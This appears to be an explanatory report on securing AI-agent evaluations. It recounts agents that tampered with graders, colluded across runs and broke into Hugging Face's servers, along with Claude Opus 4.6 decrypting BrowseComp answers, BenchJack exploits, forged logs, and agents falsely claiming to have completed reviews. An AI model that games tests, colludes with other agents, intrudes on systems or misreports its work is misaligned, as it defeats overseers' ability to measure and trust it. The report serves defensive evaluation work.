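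The ordinary runs are better evidence of how agents behave. Their instructions were to improve the score and did not suggest cheating. In half of these runs, the agent tried to change how the score was calculated or reported, which inflated the score wherever the grader was open. The logs contain no record of an agent reading the held-out data, but they could miss files opened by a separate program that the agent had started.

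These figures are a poor guide to how often a current agent would cheat. The two models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, both far smaller than the models companies now use as agents. Some of the edits may have been clumsy attempts at the task. The runs were also split equally between two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always tampered and the other never did. The stronger models in CAISI's logs did look for answers, so the lack of attempts on the data here doesn't show that current agents would leave it alone.

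In control runs where the agent made no edits, locking everything added about 2% to the median running time, and the detectors raised no false alarms. In ordinary runs, locking the grader added 25–31%, because agents triggered more rounds of evaluation, and each round needed a trusted recalculation. Locking only the data added a few per cent at most.

### Notes passed between runs

Evaluators often run hundreds of attempts at once and treat each as a separate measurement. If one agent can leave a message where another will find it, a later agent can pass by using an earlier agent's work, and the score no longer measures what either can do alone.

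This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had disabled internet access and meant the agents to work separately, but they all shared an internal server for installing software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had been leaving messages on that server since May. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the server after an outage, which wiped the messages, and restarted its evaluations. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages on the server and a way to reach the internet through it.

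METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read the benchmark's published paper and expected a second check on whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate or to find out how the grader worked.

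That effort led the agents to Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had altered the company's public models or datasets. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, whose scores had not improved.

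The two main accounts emphasize different motives. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mostly at understanding the grader, with stealing answers a lesser motive. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's three investigators, lists both among the reasons that agents gave and puts learning about the grader first. The tasks the agents were stuck on help reconcile the accounts. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages came from those 198. METR found that many of the agents involved had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. These agents had no legitimate solution to steal and could pass only by fooling the grader.

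METR's evidence is good but incomplete. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee. It reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI models read them, and it describes those models as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

Isolation between attempts has to cover every service that agents can write to, including package servers, caches and stores of old logs. The refund shop can give each attempt its own copies of these services and delete them afterwards. It can also plant a different made-up order number in each copy. If a number from one attempt turns up in another's transcript, the attempts were not separate.

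### Choosing which cases count

An agent that never sees an answer in advance can still control the data if it decides which results to report. Suppose the support agent handles all 200 test requests and gets 140 right, for a score of 70%. If it may choose which 50 cases to report, it can pick 50 of the 140 it got right and score 100%. If someone drew the 50 at random instead, the chance of getting only solved cases would be less than one in a billion.

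The selected score is also useless for comparing agents, because an agent that solved only 50 of the 200 cases could report the same 100%. A reader who sees "50 out of 50" and knows that the agent chose the cases can conclude only that it solved at least a quarter of the 200.

Selection of test cases is rarely blatant. Suppose an agent solves 140 of 200 customer requests, or 70%. It might exclude some failures as "invalid" because a tool was slow or the customer's message was ambiguous. Excluding 20 of the 60 failures raises its score to 78%, and excluding 40 raises it to 88%. The agent can also select cases without looking at the results. Suppose 150 of the requests are routine, of which it solves 130, and 50 are disputed, of which it solves 10. If it reports only the routine ones as "typical customer requests", its score rises to 87% with every number in the report still accurate.

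An evaluator can prevent cases from being selectively dropped from the score by fixing the list of cases before the run and having the grader count every one. A missing result counts as a failure unless someone who doesn't know how the agent did on that case agrees to exclude it. The report should give the number of cases planned, run and excluded along with the score.

### When an agent recognises a test

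Hiding the test data protects a test only if the agent behaves the same way in test cases as in real ones. An agent that can tell them apart could follow the rules only when it detects a test. Suppose the support agent skips the identity check for 40% of real customers. If it recognises nine test cases in ten and always checks identity in those, it will skip the check in only 4% of test cases. With a 5% limit, the shop could approve an agent that fails ten times as often in use as it did in the test.

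Agents can recognise tests. While working on a BrowseComp question, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in an evaluation and tried to identify which one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the model went through the benchmarks it knew, rejected one after checking 122 of its questions, and settled on BrowseComp. The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers but published the decryption code. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* explains that the agent found this code, wrote its own version and located the key. It then found a usable copy of the encrypted answers elsewhere on the web and decrypted them.

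The OpenAI agents also reasoned about their test, but were wrong about the second check. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend on what it believes about the grader, whether or not the belief is true.

In both cases, agents recognised a test and then tried to cheat on it. Neither case shows an agent behaving well in a test and badly with real users, which is the refund shop's main worry. They show that agents can recognise a test, but not how often agents would use that ability to behave better during one. OpenAI did find a large difference between test and production conditions, but its models behaved worse in the test. In a later evaluation based on ExploitGym, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The instructions may explain more of that change than any recognition of a test,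 but the change shows that a result from one setting may reveal little about another.

The shop can make it harder for the agent to recognize a test by building test cases from past orders with the personal details changed, and by removing giveaways such as round amounts, repeated surnames and tools that reply instantly. It should then compare how often the agent skips identity checks in testing with how often it skips them in the shop's live records. If the live rate is much higher, the test no longer measures what the agent does with customers.

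### Checking a secret test

A serious objection to hidden test data is that outsiders cannot check whether the answers are right. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, from several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by specialists, and keeps nearly all of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found faults in the grading of one problem and the wording of another, and had to change published scores. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

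The full correction came in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so some earlier failures were probably correct answers marked wrong. Outside readers who relied on the old scores had no way to find this out. They can still inspect only 12 problems, while OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and competes on it, has exclusive access to a subset.

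Keeping the answers private is still better than publishing them, because agents could look up published answers. Test owners can let outsiders check a test without publishing the answers first.

One option is to publish the program that generates the cases but keep its random seed, the number that determines which cases it produces, secret until after the test. Anyone can inspect the program for errors, and once the shop releases the seed, outsiders can regenerate the same cases and check the scores. The shop should publish a hash of the seed in advance so that it can't switch to a more favourable one later, and a second party should contribute part of the seed so that the shop can't try out thousands beforehand. METR notes that the flag the agents reconstructed in ExploitGym matched the real one "with the default seed", a shortcut that a secret seed would probably have blocked. This approach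 suits refund requests, where a program can work out the right outcome for any date and amount, much better than research mathematics, where the program would have to solve the problems it generated.

When people must write the test cases by hand, a trusted holder can keep them and run the tests for everyone. The holder should have no stake in the result and should let outside experts examine a random sample in confidence. A small sample can be enough. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, so a reviewer who drew ten at random and could recognise any error would have had less than a 1% chance of finding none. Such a check could have revealed the errors much earlier, although reviewers for problems this hard are rare and expensive.

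The holder can also publish retired cases, with the expected answers and the agents' transcripts. Outsiders can then find errors and recalculate old scores. This comes too late for decisions already made, but it shows how far to trust the holder's next set. An error in the answer key can sometimes reveal a leak, because an agent that gave the same wrong answer may have seen the key. Later models may learn published cases in training, so the holder can't reuse them and needs a steady supply of new ones. It should also run a few agents on both the old and new sets, so that a change in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

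## Control of the recorded results

An agent that can't reach the criteria or the test data can still pass if it can change what the evaluator reads about its work. Suppose the refund agent should fail because it paid €80 without checking the customer's identity. An observation, a log entry and a verdict come between the payment and the score, and a different program may produce each one.

| Stage | Honest content | What an agent with write access could put there |
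|---|---|---|
| What happened | A refund without an identity check | Nothing, since the money has gone |
| What a program observed | The identity service received no request | A stand-in for the service replies that it did |
| What a program logged | "No identity check" | "Identity confirmed" |
| What verdict the grader issued | Fail | Pass |

The agent did the same work in every row. If the agent can write to any row below the top one, it can change the score without changing the refund.

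An error in one record also carries over into the records made from it. If the agent fakes the identity service's reply, the logging program will copy the false reply into the log and the grader will pass the attempt, even if neither has been tampered with. A shop that locks only its file of verdicts has therefore protected very little. An accurate log is also not enough if the agent can overwrite the verdict, unless somebody recalculates the verdict from the log.

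### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without doing the work

Popular benchmarks protect these stages badly. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways of scoring highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. BenchJack first identifies the places where the evaluation reads something the tested agent can write. It then compares the design with a list of known flaws, writes an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

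Wang and colleagues tried this on ten benchmarks, covering software repair, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. On nine of them, the attack scored close to 100% without solving any tasks. It scored lower on AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied, but still passed every task in one subset.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it enabled the main attack |
|---|---|---|
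| Shared environment | The grader runs where the agent worked, so the agent's changes can affect it | 4 |
| Trust in the agent's output | The grader accepts a report that the agent's work can influence | 4 |
| Agent's data run as code | The grader executes something the agent wrote | 2 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the expected answers during the test | 2 |
| Loose text matching | The grader accepts an answer that merely contains the right words | 1 |
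| Gaps in the scoring rules | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |

Some benchmarks appear in two rows. Six of the ten had a shared environment, misplaced trust in the agent's output, or both. SWE-bench Verified shows how misplaced trust can arise. It applies the agent's changes to a copy of the software, runs the project's tests and reads the test report. Before running the tests, it restores its own test files but leaves other files the agent added, which can change what the testing software reports.

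BenchJack listed 219 flaws altogether. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to cheat. One flaw in the shared design could push a score to 100%, while dozens of badly written tasks may barely change it.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of those four were exploitable, and two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

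Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a repair closes one route but leaves the agent with the same access, so a benchmark needs a new design if the agent and the grader share an environment. This explanation fits Terminal-Bench well but fits SWE-bench Pro less well, because repairs made SWE-bench Pro much safer even though it had both of the most common flaws.

None of this shows that published scores are false, since BenchJack had instructions to cheat. An agent that scores 60% on one of these benchmarks may have earned every point, but a reader can't tell from the score whether it did. In terms of the earlier refund calculation, a faulty agent that tries to force a pass on these benchmarks can do so in nearly every attempt.

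### Running the tests in one place and judging them in another

Moving the tests to a clean machine doesn't fully protect the results, because the evaluator usually has to run the program being tested, and the program can interfere with the test while it runs. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers put the grader in a separate, clean environment and hardened it repeatedly. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

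Their own system, SplitBench, therefore also separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to change the interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that a user can select every second character of a piece of text. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` must return `"ace"`. The benchmark's original test puts the expression and the expected answer in the same program that runs the agent's interpreter, but SplitBench separates the expression from the answer.

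1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can run as many trials as it likes, and none of them counts.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench copies out the files it changed. It takes them only from the interpreter's folder and leaves out test files and compiled programs, so a system tool that the agent has replaced stays behind.
3. SplitBench adds the captured files to a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there.
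4. The grader, which runs outside that environment, sends in a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`. It keeps `"ace"` to itself.
5. A small program called an adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out, without judging it.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right form and size.
7. The grader compares the returned values with the expected ones and issues the verdict.

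The agent's code may take over everything in the test environment, including the adapter. Reporting that all the tests passed doesn't help it, because the grader requires the value of each expression. The code has to return `"ace"` and the right value for every other expression, and it receives the list of expressions only after the agent has stopped working. If the tests are thorough, the code needs a working interpreter to return the right values. The test environment has no network connection, and SplitBench destroys it afterwards, so the code can't send the list anywhere.

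The reply itself can still do damage. An early version of one task's grader reserved memory based on a number from the agent's program, so an enormous number could have exhausted the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits every grader's memory and counts a crash as a failure.

### How well the separation works

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 (a set of long software-engineering tasks). The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other tasks required something that cannot be checked in SplitBench, such as a service that keeps running or a program that meets a speed target.

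Houlamy and colleagues gave the same finished files to SplitBench and to each benchmark's native grader to check whether the conversions graded honest work as before. The two agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the native grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had altered or added test files, which the native grader then used. The last involved a program whose result depended on timing. The 98.7% excludes seven attempts whose files SplitBench rejected because of a conversion error, and counting those as disagreements would lower it to 98.2%.

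In the harder test, an attacker, Claude Opus 5.5, was told to pass each task without solving it. It made two attempts at each of the 180 tasks, one with a description of SplitBench's design and one with the grading code as well. It never had the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 attempts. Of the remaining 307, SplitBench rejected 243 and passed 64.

| Why an unsolved task passed | Attacker knew the design (139 attempts) | Attacker also had the grading code (168 attempts) | Total |
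|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Answers already public | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Error in converting the task | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All causes | 22 | 42 | 64 |

Separation cannot fix the weak tests, because the fault is in their criteria. One task asks the agent to count the tokens (small units of text) in a dataset and write the number in a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote down every number below ten million. Faults like this affected at least 34 of the 180 tasks.

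The three faked implementations show a limit of grading code by the values it returns. In one, the agent had to add new statistics functions to a software library. Its code instead forwarded the test's requests to a different library that already had those functions, and returned the correct results. The grader could verify the values but not their source. A person reading the stored files could have noticed the substitution.

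The row of zeros is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that SplitBench has no flaws. If the attempts were independent, a flaw that worked more than about 1% of the time would probably have turned up in 307 of them. But one model made all the attempts, two on most tasks. The model was also told not to try to escape its container, the isolated environment it ran in, because without that instruction its safeguards stopped it. SplitBench depends on agents staying inside the container, and agents broke out of one in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

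Comparisons with the native graders need similar care. Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to SplitBench only once it rejected the attacks prepared for it, so SplitBench necessarily accepted none of the 429 attacks. It is more informative that the native graders accepted 230 of them during conversion.

DeepSWE uses regression tests, sometimes thousands in one task, to check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the testing software's report on these tests instead of comparing values. An agent's code could forge that report and hide damage to an old feature, although it would still have to return the right values for the new one.

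The refund shop couldn't use SplitBench unmodified, because its agent produces payments and messages instead of files, but the shop can still follow the same rule. The shop should keep the expected outcome and the verdict on a machine that neither the agent nor anything the agent has written can reach, and the grader should take the values it compares from the payment service.

### What a hash-chained log can prove

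Anyone who wants to recheck a verdict needs a log and a way to know that nobody has edited it since. Many developers offer a hash-chained log for this purpose. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for controlling agents' tool calls, describes a typical design.

1. The logging program gives each new entry a number.
2. It copies the previous entry's hash into the new entry.
3. It calculates the new entry's own hash from its number, its content and the previous hash.
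4. A checker later recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

For the faulty refund, the log might look like this, with invented hashes far shorter than real ones.

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the order | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Identity confirmed | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Refunded €80 | b940 | 2fd6 |

If someone changes entry 3 to "Refunded €8", its content no longer produces the hash 2fd6. If someone changes entry 2 and recalculates its hash, entry 3 still contains the old one, b940, and the mismatch reveals the change. To hide an edit, a person has to recalculate the hashes of the edited entry and every entry after it.

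Anyone who controls the whole log can do that. They can also delete entries from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents that design genetic sequences, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Entries 1 and 2 would still pass the check without the refund. The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to another party. A rewritten or shortened log will then not match the copy.

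Crosby and Wallach stress in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that tampering goes undetected unless someone audits the log. To make audits more efficient, they arranged the log's hashes in a tree. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with a simple chain of hashes, but takes about 3 kilobytes with the tree.

These measures protect entries only after the logging program has written them. Entry 2 in the table was false from the start, because the agent never checked the customer's identity, but every hash still matches. Schneier and Kelsey wrote in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that once an attacker controls the machine that keeps the log, it will record whatever the attacker wants. An agent that keeps its own log has that control from the first entry.

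Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*, using a coding tool, aider. An agent's harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's log and then made the harness falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

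In a review of 16 frameworks for building agents, none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model did most of the review by reading the frameworks' source code, but a model from another company also found no such record.

### A second record from a different writer

Careful reading can't replace a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. One of the best model readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

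A second log worked much better. Dai and colleagues ran a program outside the harness to record every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record. If a message appeared only in the outside log, the harness had left it out, and if it appeared only in the harness's record, the harness had invented or reworded it.

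This comparison exposed all 28 of the falsified aider records. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented text in the 84 unaltered records. It also correctly reported missing messages in 15 of those 84. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Closer inspection showed that 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records in the test were missing replies for this reason, although nobody had tampered with them and nothing in them indicated a gap.

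The outside log also has weaknesses. If the harness shows the model a false test result, the log of messages will contain it too. Dai and colleagues detected this in all 11 runs, but only because they had also logged whether each test process succeeded or failed. The company running the agent could also rewrite the outside log. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues compared the log with the model provider's own copies, and all 708 calls matched. The experiments covered five harnesses and coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so the detection rates may differ for agents that work for days.

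Even truthful records may not settle a claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log, a server that stores approvals and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep relevant records. For one email, all three records match. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway delivered the message, but the server has no approval, so the firm's claim is false. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved the email.

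One well-documented exception refutes the claim that every email was approved, but supporting it requires a list of every email and an approval for each. That list can't come from the agent's log, because it would omit any email the agent didn't log. To find out whether the agent checked identity before every refund, the refund shop should likewise start from the payment service's list of refunds and look in the identity service's records for a check before each one.

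### What agents say about their own work

The agent's closing message is also a record, and often the only one that a busy person reads. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how far to trust it. The researchers gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model had to review a set of files small enough to hold in memory at once, then report how it had scoped the review.

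Smyth and colleagues used the transcripts to work out which files each agent had opened. They counted a whole file as read if the transcript contained one distinctive line from it. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, said nothing about the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

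| Model | Reviews that touched every file | Incomplete reviews with a false claim of completeness | Incomplete reviews silent about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% |

When agents claimed to have touched every file, the claim was true at most about 47% of the time. They touched every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. The 47% assumes that they also claimed completeness in all 366 complete runs.

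Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed the most, 77%, but their readers at least knew that some files remained unchecked. In a separate experiment, telling agents to share the work with helper agents made complete reviews more common, but agents whose reviews were still incomplete were no more honest about it.

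These rates come from only five jobs, which the researchers designed to be demanding and refined mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. An agent with three short files to read would probably do better. The split between false claims and silence also depends on how the judge model interpreted each report, though the count of unread files does not. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that sound complete, but they did not test this.

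An evaluator can use the tool calls, rather than the agent's summary, to work out what the agent read. This requires a transcript the agent cannot edit. After the Hugging Face incident, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that agents had faked small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### One set of attempts, three headline figures

Even with an accurate log, the evaluator must decide how to count each attempt. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR found many attempts in which the model had exploited a bug in the test or used a method the task prohibited, and it calculated the horizon in three ways.

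| How METR counted the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same work for both. An ordinary pass rate would vary much less. If an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20, it scores 50% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 62.5% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as passes. A time horizon can vary more because it depends heavily on a few very long tasks.

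None of the three methods is neutral. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 8 of its 11 leaked BrowseComp questions right when Anthropic ran them again. Counting it as a success treats the exploit as the skill that METR wanted to measure. Leaving it out left METR without data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. All three methods also count undetected cheating as a success. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement.

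A developer who could choose the method after seeing the results could report anything from 11 hours to more than 270. The evaluator should therefore choose the method beforehand. It should also record separately whether each attempt met the criteria and whether the agent appears to have cheated, so that a reader who prefers another method can recalculate the score. METR published all three estimates, which is the next best option.

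OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results because METR had received confidential information. METR states that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that the review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

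## Why a second model can repeat the first one's mistake

A team that has protected its records still has to review them, and it will often use a judge model for questions that depend on meaning. Since any judge makes mistakes, the team may add a second one and require both to approve. The second judge is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. A common-cause error is a mistake that two evaluators, or an agent and its evaluator, both make because they share a source.

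A second model can repeat the first one's mistake because the two share a weakness or because they rely on the same evidence. Similar training can leave both models bad at the same cases. Two models that read the same false record can reason well and still reach the same wrong verdict. A better model, or one less similar to the first, might overcome a shared weakness, but no model can correct a false record if it has nothing else to read.

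### When the same cases are hard for both

Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of faulty refunds. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Some faults are harder to spot than others, though. Almost any judge will notice a refund of €800 on an €80 order, but fewer will notice that the agent asked only for the customer's name and called this an identity check. Suppose one fault in ten is hard to spot, and the same faults are hard for both judges.

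| Kind of fault | Share of all faults | Each judge misses | Both judges miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 30.25% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each judge still misses 10% of faulty refunds overall, but 3.25% are now missed by both. Of 1,000 faulty refunds, about 33 would get past both judges, while a shop that assumed the judges' errors were independent would expect 10. The hard faults account for 93% of the refunds that both judges miss.

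The judges in this example never communicate, and on any one refund their mistakes are independent. The correlation comes entirely from the cases. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee made this argument in 1985 about separately written computer programs. If θ is the chance that an evaluator misses a particular fault, the chance that two evaluators both miss it is θ². Averaging over all faults gives

P(both miss) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

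In the example this is 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.0325. A variance is never negative, so two evaluators who find the same cases hard can't do better than two whose errors are independent, and they do worse whenever difficulty varies.

Two judges can miss fewer faults in common than independent judges would if they find different cases hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods. Suppose that each judge still misses 55% of the tenth of faults it finds hard and 5% of the rest, but the two tenths do not overlap. On the 20% of faults that are hard for one judge, both miss 0.55 × 0.05 = 2.75%, and on the rest both miss 0.25%. Overall, both miss 0.75%, compared with 1% for independent judges. A shop should therefore look for a second judge with different weaknesses, even if it is no more accurate than the first.

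### The experiment with 27 programmers

Engineers had hoped to make software reliable by running several separately written programs and taking the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. It works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether they do. They had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

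The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to the survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), the programs had very few faults, so poor workmanship doesn't explain this, but some of the same errors appeared in more than one program. The experimenters later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in geometric calculations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the result to programmers interpreting an ambiguous specification the same way, using common design strategies and reasoning in similar ways.

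The experiment covered a single problem and used student programmers, so its results do not show how strongly programs fail together in general. Researchers have also disagreed about its practical importance. Hatton argued in 1997 that several programs can be more reliable than one even if they do not fail independently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. It used 69 combinations of 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on the same input about 115 times in a million, but this happened 429 times.

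The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs took a shortcut and calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Using different coding tools helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of same-tool pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-tool pairs. However, the programs written with OpenAI's Codex had no failures.

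The experiment also supports Hatton. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Single programs averaged 387 failures, and groups averaged 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. Voting helped less with faults that many programs shared. The published totals imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and a group fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its members have that fault. About 32% of the groups failed at least once, compared with 44% of the single programs.

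### How alike language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the same problem in question answering, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking run at Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

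Random picking is a weak baseline for judging whether two models share mistakes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who studied separately would also choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random. An error in the answer key would also make two good models look wrong in the same way. But these explanations do not help an organization that relies on models to check each other, because a judge model will approve a tempting wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

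Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Their measure deals with the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. An older measure, on which Goel and colleagues built, therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

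similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also checks whether two wrong answers are the same and accounts for each model's confidence. They found that similarity rose with capability. Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, so they establish a trend up to early 2025 but do not show how alike the newest models are.

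### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

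A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose there are k judges, each judge's error has variance v, and every pair of judges has correlation r. The variance of their average error is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent judges it would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The nine judges were therefore about as informative as two independent ones. A panel with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes however large it was, because n approaches 1/r as k grows.

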